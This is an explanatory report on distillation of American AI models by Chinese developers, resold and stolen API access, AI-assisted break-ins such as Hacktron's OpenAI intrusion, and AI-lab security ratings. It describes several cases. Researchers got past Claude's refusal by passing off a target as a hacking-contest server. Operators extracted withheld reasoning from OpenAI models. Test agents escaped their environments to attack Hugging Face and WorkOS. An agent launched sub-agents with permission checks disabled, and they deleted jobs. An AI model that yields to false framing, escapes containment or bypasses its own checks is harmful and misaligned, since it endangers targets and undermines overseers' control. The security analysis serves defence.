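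A model's reasoning is often more useful for training a copy than its answers are. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they reply, and a student model trained on this text learns how to approach a problem. The teacher model can also score the student's own attempts against a grading rule. DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude in this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

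The copier does not get the teacher's weights, training methods or original data, and it needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it. When a better teacher comes out, the copier has to start collecting outputs again. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House, which wants to stop the practice, wrote that the resulting products only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

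Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, in which a student model trained on reasoning copied from a teacher model got better at many kinds of task. Its dangerous abilities in biology and hacking improved even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. The student did not acquire the teacher's safeguards.

Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Customers can use a model's answers in their work, but the big American companies' terms forbid using them to build a rival model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer who uses Claude to build a rival model breaks a second rule by having an account.

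### What the companies allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after the release of R1, and again on 12 February 2026 in a memo to American lawmakers. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work and was disguising how it got access, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The same week, Google described a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for an advantage, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

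Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million question-and-answer exchanges. In September it made similar accusations against seven Chinese developers, citing much higher numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
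| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

Anthropic could count the exchanges in its own records but had to infer who was behind them, which it said it did with "high confidence" in each case. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

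Anthropic also alleges in the September report that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Some customers had included secrets in their requests, and one request relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, customers who chose a Chinese model to keep their data away from American companies may have had it sent to one without their knowledge.

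OpenAI followed on 30 September by accusing people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated its models into repeating reasoning that the company encrypts and withholds from users. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on two days in July. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests worked or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

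### Washington's accusations and Beijing's replies

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, published a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and help them develop defences. He also said the government would "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable, but the memo imposed no penalty. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* described the Chinese companies as "cracking into the United States’s networks", which confuses distillation with a break-in.

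China rejected the allegations, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about China's open models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a week the White House accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce argued that the accusation had no factual basis because Chinese models are released very close in time to American ones, and sometimes before them. That defence is weak if MiniMax really could switch to distilling a new model in a day. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observes in its note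 on *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that developers in both countries commonly do it.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that this had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

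The agencies may have secret evidence, but some details of what they published are odd. They say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to build on. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable for K3, but Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot using mostly Opus, an older line of models. The only developer that the report describes trying to copy Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

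None of this clears the Chinese companies, since the reports agree on the general pattern and three American competitors say they saw it separately. How much the copying helped is much less certain. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded in spring 2026 that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The agencies have since asserted that it is central, citing mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company could collect millions of a model's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

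### Why distillers are hard to catch

A single request from a distiller can look like any other. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. It also looks for accounts that share a payment method or network address, or that send synchronized requests.

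Usage limits on each account wouldn't catch much of this copying. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily reach, and OpenAI's average about four. Alibaba's operators were more conspicuous, sending nearly three million requests a day at their peak from some 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account each day.

Many of the requests come through resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a trade that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. If a check requires a live person, agents may travel to a poor country and recruit one. The customers include students, professors and programmers who simply want to use Claude, and they pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. One reseller's network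 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with these customers' ordinary ones.

Resellers can charge such prices partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations. A developer that buys these records can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any questions, so it has no account for Anthropic to find. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct requests.

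The AI company can instead make the answers less useful for training a copy. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is worse training material than the full text. The summary is also less useful to an honest developer trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file, because it may leave out the step where the mistake happened. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for extracting the hidden reasoning. Some ordinary programs also change earlier parts of a conversation to shorten it.

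The three agencies go further and advise companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say that distillers already test answers for signs of such countermeasures, so they may be better prepared than that customer.

Safeguards on one model can also push copying to other models. Zhipu's researchers wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards hindered them. According to Anthropic, they switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Companies could catch more of this copying by sharing information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so. Just Security reports that they share little because they worry about antitrust law. It recommends that the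 government state that sharing narrow security details is legal.

### The bills in Congress

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the resellers that supply them, and would put the attackers on a public list. Officials would then have to consider adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their American property.

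The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three China measures for the defence bill, but according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, these concern chips and the machines that make them. If the distillation bill has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

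A second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared on 22 October. It would have NIST, the American standards agency, define a distillation attack and publish voluntary advice on preventing one. It has gone to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The government can already blacklist companies without a new law. Uren reports that the government planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. He doubts that anything short of a general ban on access would end the trade, because he expects resellers to adapt to lesser measures.

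### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls distillation intellectual property theft. The House committee on China wants the Commerce Department to treat it as industrial espionage (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of what they spend (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). If he is right, American companies may struggle to earn back what they spend on research.

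But the distiller receives answers that the company chose to sell, and the company still has its model. The distiller has clearly broken the contract. The Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) sets out the objections to basing Huizenga's bill on that breach. Terms of service are private documents that differ between companies and can change at any time. The public list of attackers might also rest on AI companies' allegations, without independent checks. Critics want the law to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case.

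That narrower test has some appeal because the fraud is the least disputed part. Anthropic says resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from its customers, which would be a crime regardless of how anyone used the answers. But the test would leave a gap, because a developer that buys conversation records can say somebody else committed the fraud.

China says that distillation is neutral and common, and that the Americans apply a double standard. The American companies are in an awkward position because, as Johnson notes, writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training models on their work without permission or payment. The companies' best reply is that learning from published work is different from using false identities to get around a ban, though that won't satisfy an author whose book a company took from a pirate site.

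Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for anyone to download, so Thinking Machines did not need a false account.

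## July to November 2026: AI-assisted break-ins and stolen AI accounts

The resellers who supply distillers get some of their access from stolen API keys. In autumn 2026 attackers broke into several software companies that stored these keys for customers, and some attackers used AI agents to find keys. Researchers had also used AI to break into OpenAI that July, but they reported what they had done.

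### Three researchers and a help forum

Hacktron is a startup that uses AI to look for security flaws. In July 2026 three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, examined the public help forum where OpenAI's customers and employees discuss its products. (A hacker had entered a different, internal forum in 2023.) Members can sign in to the public forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum might be able to get further into the company. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they reached OpenAI's internal repository less than 72 hours after they started.

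The forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program that another company makes and hosts. Discourse used a free software library called libheif to read pictures that members uploaded in certain formats. A flaw in libheif let an attacker run commands on the server by uploading a specially prepared picture.

A fix existed but had not reached the forum. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, compared Hacktron's account with the public security notices and found that the flaw had been public since 19 May. Discourse got the library from Debian, a free operating system. Debian's maintainers copy security fixes into the older versions of software that they distribute, but had not yet copied this one. Hacktron suggests this was because the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without saying that the change mattered for security.

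With control of the server, the researchers obtained forum members' sign-in tokens. The tokens should have worked only on the forum, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, also accepted them. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and an attacker could take over their accounts without them clicking on anything.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's repositories on GitHub. The researchers used that employee's account to ask Codex to propose a change to the main internal repository. The change would have added the researchers' team name and a link to their social media accounts to a documentation file. They say OpenAI did not accept the change, and that they stopped testing at that point.

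### What Claude contributed

The researchers started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which inspected the forum software and found the missing fix. It also wrote an attack, but this worked only with a common protection switched off. The protection, address space layout randomisation, puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory so that attackers don't know where to find it. Claude failed to get past this protection in several more sessions.

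Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. Within three hours the model had produced an attack that worked on a Mac, and by six the next morning it had one that worked on the researchers' copy of the forum software. They then left it to attack a Discourse forum they had set up online, which they made look like a target in a hacking contest because Claude refused to write attacks on remote servers. When they checked at ten, Claude had broken in, and they used its program against OpenAI's forum.

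The researchers had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals, according to *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, Mint's reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Claude's refusal shows that this version still had some limits, but a false description of the target was enough to get past them, as it had been for the Aur0ra gang.

Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security told the Journal that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding flaws like this one, and that AI agents now give less skilled people the same ability. The Hacktron case only partly supports this. Claude saved the researchers a great deal of work, but they were experts who chose the target and guessed that the sign-in system might be weak. Hacktron says skilled human guidance remained important.

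Hacktron reports spending less than $3,000 on AI models. That figure excludes the researchers' pay and covers a two-month project in which the team also used flaws in the same kind of software to attack Slack, Meta and other companies, so the OpenAI part probably cost much less. That part took the agent a few days and the researchers a few hours.

Across the whole project, the researchers sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. As far as they know, only the online shopping company Shopify noticed.

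### June or July, and what the researchers read

Hacktron correctly dates the break-in to July. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts it in June, but also says that the researchers succeeded only after the release of Opus 5. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, reported that release on the day it happened, 24 July.

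OpenAI said that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded testing on the forum. Hacktron included this comment in its own account of the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes the researchers as working under the programme, which misleadingly suggests that they had OpenAI's permission. They did report the break-in through the programme, and OpenAI paid them $6,500, but the payment was for the flaw in its sign-in system. The researchers also took over the employee's account after sending their first report, to show how serious the flaw was.

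The hardest conflict to settle is whether Hacktron's researchers read internal files. Hacktron says it proved its access without looking at any internal code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the team neither studied nor downloaded any. OpenAI said its review found "limited reads" of code changes and of a private repository's metadata, such as file names and dates. Both accounts could be true if Codex looked up what it needed to propose the change and the researchers did not ask to see more. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's logs.

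The researchers could have taken much more. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, its page on the wider project, lists a copy of OpenAI's private repositories among the things an attacker could have obtained. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the main repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets. They did not think it contained model weights, and nothing suggests the researchers reached any.

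### One control that would have broken the chain

If OpenAI had made the sign-in tokens valid only on the forum, the researchers could not have used them to open anyone's ChatGPT or Codex account. They would still have controlled a public forum and whatever its members had stored on it.

Updating libheif would have blocked this attack, but the weakness in the sign-in system would have remained. Hacktron points out that an intruder in any other service that used OpenAI's sign-in system could have reached the same accounts. Requiring a second engineer to approve code changes protects a repository from unwanted changes, but it doesn't stop an assistant from reading everything its owner has allowed it to read. An employee who connects an assistant to GitHub, Slack and email makes all three depend on the security of one account.

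OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It limited what forum tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. Discourse told the Journal that it fixed its own flaw on 25 July, the day it heard about it, while Hacktron says the fix was ready two days later. Discourse also began processing pictures in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes it harder for an attack to spread to the rest of the server. Hacktron recommends that other companies do the same and switch off picture formats they don't need.

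About two weeks before the Hacktron break-in, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that after the two incidents the company moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to work on defence. He said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

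### Running AI on someone else's account

Intruders may want free use of an AI company's models even if they don't want its secrets. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials and used them to run AI models at the victims' expense. Sysdig called this LLMjacking (LLM stands for "large language model") and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. It suspected that the attackers were selling the access to others. By 2026, resellers such as Jet Night were selling such access as a regular business.

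An ordinary API key gives access to one company's models. A stolen cloud account may be worth more, because the big cloud companies offer models from several developers and also rent out chips.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports Google's findings that attackers stole API credentials and used victims' cloud accounts to run their own AI. Google suspects one group with links to China of installing a freely available model in the cloud accounts it broke into. When attackers do this, the victim supplies the computing power, and no AI company can see what they ask the model to do.

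AI agents also help thieves find the keys. ARTEX, a free program published on 26 July 2026, uses AI agents to plan and carry out an attack after a person sets the goal. Its author meant it for authorised security tests, but attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

Microsoft found that attackers had been using ARTEX since August to search GitHub for leaked secrets. The agents tested the credentials they found, used the working ones to enter companies' Microsoft cloud accounts, and stole more credentials there, including keys to AI services. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes, which leaves almost no time to cancel a key published by mistake. In October, CrowdStrike reported that a criminal had used ARTEX against a South Korean finance company.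 ARTEX's author then stopped publishing the code, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub.

### What one stolen key can cost in a day

A thief who steals a key to Claude Opus 5 could sell access to programmers. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in July 2026, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's writing speed as 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, one session writing nonstop for 24 hours produces about 4.6 million tokens, which cost $114.

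A coding agent usually reads much more than it writes, because it rereads files and earlier messages at every step. If it reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the reading costs another $228 and the session costs $342 a day.

A reseller with many customers would run many sessions at once, and with 100 sessions the key's owner would owe about $34,000 after one day. The same amount of text would cost about $68,000 on Claude Fable 5, whose price per token was twice as high at its June release, according to Codersera's *Claude Fable 5*.

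These are list prices from summer 2026. Discounts for text the model has already processed could make the bill much smaller, and the AI company's account limits might stop the thief early. But some thefts cost far more. Jet Night's supplier ran up a bill of nearly a million dollars in under eight hours, about as much as 8,800 sessions like this one.

### The breaches of October and November

Breaking into a company that stores keys for thousands of customers is more efficient than stealing keys one at a time, because a thief with a single key has to find a new victim once its owner notices. On 16 October 2026 attackers broke into such a company's service, OpenCode Console, which manages programmers' keys to AI models. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that users found charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.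 OpenCode warned users the next day and told them to replace their keys, but it has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, which would mean that somebody used the keys to collect training data. This is plausible, since Anthropic says that the resellers who supply distillers use keys stolen from its customers. The bills don't prove it, though, because a reseller serving only ordinary programmers could have run up the same charges.

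Four days later an attacker broke into Railway, which runs other companies' programs on its servers. Customers store passwords and AI keys there as environment variables. Railway encrypts the variables but has to decrypt them for the programs to use, so an intruder who gets far enough into its systems may be able to decrypt them too.

According to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), the attack began at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and engineers learned of it six and a half hours later. The attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85 percent of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway told the public almost 31 hours after its engineers learned of the attack. That first notice, Cooper's *Security Disclosure* (2026), advised all customers to replace every key and password they had stored with Railway.

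Cooper also wrote that Railway believed the attack was one of a series on platform companies, aimed at businesses that run AI models for others. Railway had asked those businesses to cancel its customers' keys. Cancelling a key can stop a thief sooner than waiting for the customer to read an email, but programs that use the key lose access to the model until the customer supplies a new one.

On 21 October, about four and a half hours after the poisoned version appeared, the attacker behind LiteLLM's second breach was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Wiz linked this behaviour to LLMjacking.

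Two more platforms then disclosed breaches. Northflank, which also runs customers' programs, told its customers to assume the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables. Customers later reported that someone was using their AI keys, according to TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach*. On 1 November Trigger.dev, which the second Shai-Hulud worm had hit a year earlier, announced that an attacker had reached the environment variables of some of its customers. The announcement, Allam's *Security Disclosure* (2026), does not mention AI keys, but customers who run AI agents on Trigger.dev may well have stored keys in those variables.

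*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links these two breaches, and a third at WorkOS, to stolen AI access and AI-assisted hacking tools. The evidence of stolen AI access is strongest for Northflank, whose customers saw someone else use their keys, and is circumstantial for Trigger.dev. None of the companies has shown that a single attacker was behind all three breaches.

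### WorkOS and the researcher's agent

The developer-tools company WorkOS announced on 6 November, two days after Arghire's article, that its intruder was an AI agent run by a security researcher. The agent had entered an internal application used by WorkOS's sales teams and copied customer data. The researcher was measuring how well ARTEX could hack and said that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment.

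The data included business contacts, account histories and summaries of conversations with customers, according to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*. None of it would let anyone use an AI model for free. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data without sharing it.

An outside firm found that the times and requests in the researcher's records matched WorkOS's logs. This is good evidence of whose agent it was, but it does not show that the escape was an accident. Neither side has published an explanation of how the agent got out.

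WorkOS admitted that its own security was also at fault. The sales application was open to the internet, a predictable credential left over from development still worked, and there was no limit on how many requests a user could make. The agent first got in on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, when the agent copied a large amount of data. WorkOS has since removed all its internally developed tools from the internet. Doing this earlier with the sales application would have kept the agent out, regardless of how it had escaped.

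### Stolen access as a hacking tool

Some of the stolen access ends up with other attackers. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC warned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks and said that attackers were using illegally resold access to models, among other things, CyberScoop reported. A software company whose key leaks may therefore be paying for the AI used in an attack on another organization, such as a hospital.

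The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals also sell access to accounts with fewer restrictions on hacking, the kind Hacktron used, for as little as $800. Anthropic vets the professionals who apply for these accounts, but that does little good if someone later steals or sells the login. AI companies could require a hardware key to sign in to these accounts and watch for use from unfamiliar places.

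For ordinary API keys, Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock, which sells security tests, recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap set with the AI company. A daily cap of $500 would have reduced the $34,000 loss in the worked example to $500. But the thief would have reached the cap in about 21 minutes, and the owner's product would then have stopped working too.

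## To December 2026: State-backed espionage and the state of the defences

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that hackers suspected of working from China had tried to break into its employees' computers. The group, known as SweetSpecter, emailed staff at their work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error. The attached file would have installed a program that let the hackers control the computer, take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI said its defences had kept the messages out of employees' work inboxes. The group had also used ChatGPT for help with its hacking, and OpenAI banned its accounts.

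Because the attack failed, outsiders can only guess what the hackers would have taken. One employee's computer might have given them code and internal documents, as in the hypothetical case of Ruta, or only a way to send more convincing emails.

### What CrowdStrike counted

CrowdStrike's June 2026 report covers April 2025 to March 2026. It attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the technology sector to groups linked to China. That figure is for the whole sector, so it doesn't show how often those groups break into AI developers.

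CrowdStrike reports that one Chinese group targeted the mail systems of technology firms in East and Southeast Asia, which might have let it read government messages. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, mostly American and in many industries. A third exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access afterwards. CrowdStrike does not mention an AI developer in any of these examples.

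CrowdStrike infers the groups' motives from their choice of victims. It writes that their operations "appear to be driven by" an interest in technology and intellectual property, and that AI is "likely" a valuable target because China wants to be self-sufficient in important technologies. In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike expresses much more certainty that China is stealing AI capabilities it can't build. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and China denies such accusations.

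Google's account of a Chinese state group that sought AI research in North America is better evidence of motive because it describes what the intruders were looking for. However, they were not looking for it in AI companies.

North Korean groups were active too. Members of one, which CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima, use false identities to get remote technical jobs. According to CrowdStrike, this group accounted for 47 percent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which a person types commands instead of relying on automated malware. The Chinese 58 percent is a share of a different total. A podcast description, CrowdStrike's *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can't Build* (2026), gives it as a share of interactive intrusions too, which is impossible because the two figures add up to 105 percent.

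CrowdStrike thinks the false employees mainly want their salaries, which help to fund the North Korean regime. But a company that hires one still gives a foreign state's agent a login to its systems.

North Korean malware has also run inside a leading AI company at least once, if CrowdStrike is right about who compromised the Axios package that reached OpenAI's build pipeline in March 2026. Axios had so many users that the attackers may not have been targeting OpenAI specifically.

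### No known theft of a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. As of 5 December 2026, there is no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights from a leading laboratory.

TIME's *Exclusive Report: Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, published in April 2025, covers research by Gladstone AI. Gladstone's researchers spoke to national security officials and data centre operators, and learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article does not name the company or the attackers, or say what they took, which could have been model weights, source code or the building's plans.

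The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state that stole a model could run it in secret for years. The victim might not notice the theft. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads but did not notice them for more than a year. A victim that did notice would often have no legal duty to tell the public. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 break-in until a newspaper found out. Intelligence agencies that learned of a theft might classify the information to protect their sources.

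How far the absence of reported thefts should lower an estimate that one has happened depends almost entirely on how often thefts become public, which nobody knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimated chance that a state had stolen a frontier model was 20 percent, and that one such theft in four would become public. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 16 percent. If 19 thefts in 20 became public, it should lower the estimate to about 1 percent.

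There is some indirect evidence against a theft. Chinese developers have allegedly gone to great trouble to distil American models, which would make less sense if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service that stole a model might not share it with DeepSeek or Moonshot, since a commercial product could reveal the theft.

### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. A company at SL3 should be able to stop organised criminals and insiders, but not a leading state's intelligence service. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah.

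Because the levels are not a certification standard, two competent assessors might disagree about whether a company had reached SL3. They would be much less likely to disagree about SL4, which requires equipment and working habits that a visitor would easily notice.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers even SL3 well below what a company needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

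Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models from states is a matter of national security that requires companies and government to work together. It agreed that this would take more investment. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Neither reply disputes the rating. ynet, an Israeli news site, points out that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

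### What Anthropic had already conceded

The rating should not have surprised readers of Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the document. Anthropic wrote that its protections were meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

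In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections did not cover the most capable insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to cover. This came close to what Rosen said in December. Anthropic had made the same admission when it introduced the protections in May 2025, so the gap had existed for at least 15 months.

The risk report describes ten controls on the weights. They include measures that Anthropic announced in 2025, such as limits on outgoing data, as well as hardware login keys and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but the public version omits the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls. A public list of weak points would help thieves, but without it outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

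Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. The company keeps adding computing sites run by different providers, whose security varies. Models are also improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly, a rival or a state that wants a model without safeguards has more reason to steal the weights.

Some incidents in the report show how hard it is to monitor insiders. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection system to get an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public and which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

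In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive material. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of the agents and found out only because of the deletion. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this. An agent that had quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all activity on sensitive clusters.

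In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had disclosed so much that it did not have to. A company that publishes less may look safer even if it has the same problems.

### Ruta's day at SL4

Rosen said that protection against a capable state would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. RAND includes all three measures in its higher security levels, and they would considerably change how engineers work.

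Suppose Ruta's employer moves to SL4. Her laptop can no longer send instructions to the servers that hold the weights, so she works on the weights from a computer on a separate network. That computer has no web browser, Slack or access to the public package registries. Before she can put an article or a sample of data on it, someone has to check the file. She can't use her coding assistant there either, unless the company runs a copy of its model inside the isolated network.

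Ruta's package for drawing charts is a bigger problem. Somebody has to review it and every package it depends on, then do the same for each update. If it fails the review, she may have to wait for a colleague to write a simpler replacement, or manage without charts. The review would also have kept out the package that infected her laptop.

When Ruta changes code that can reach the weights, someone else has to approve the change, and it then can't take effect for at least 24 hours. That delay is reasonable for finished software, but research is mostly trying things that don't work. A fault that takes five attempts to fix would have taken an afternoon before the move and now takes most of a week. The company also pays for any expensive chips that sit idle in the meantime.

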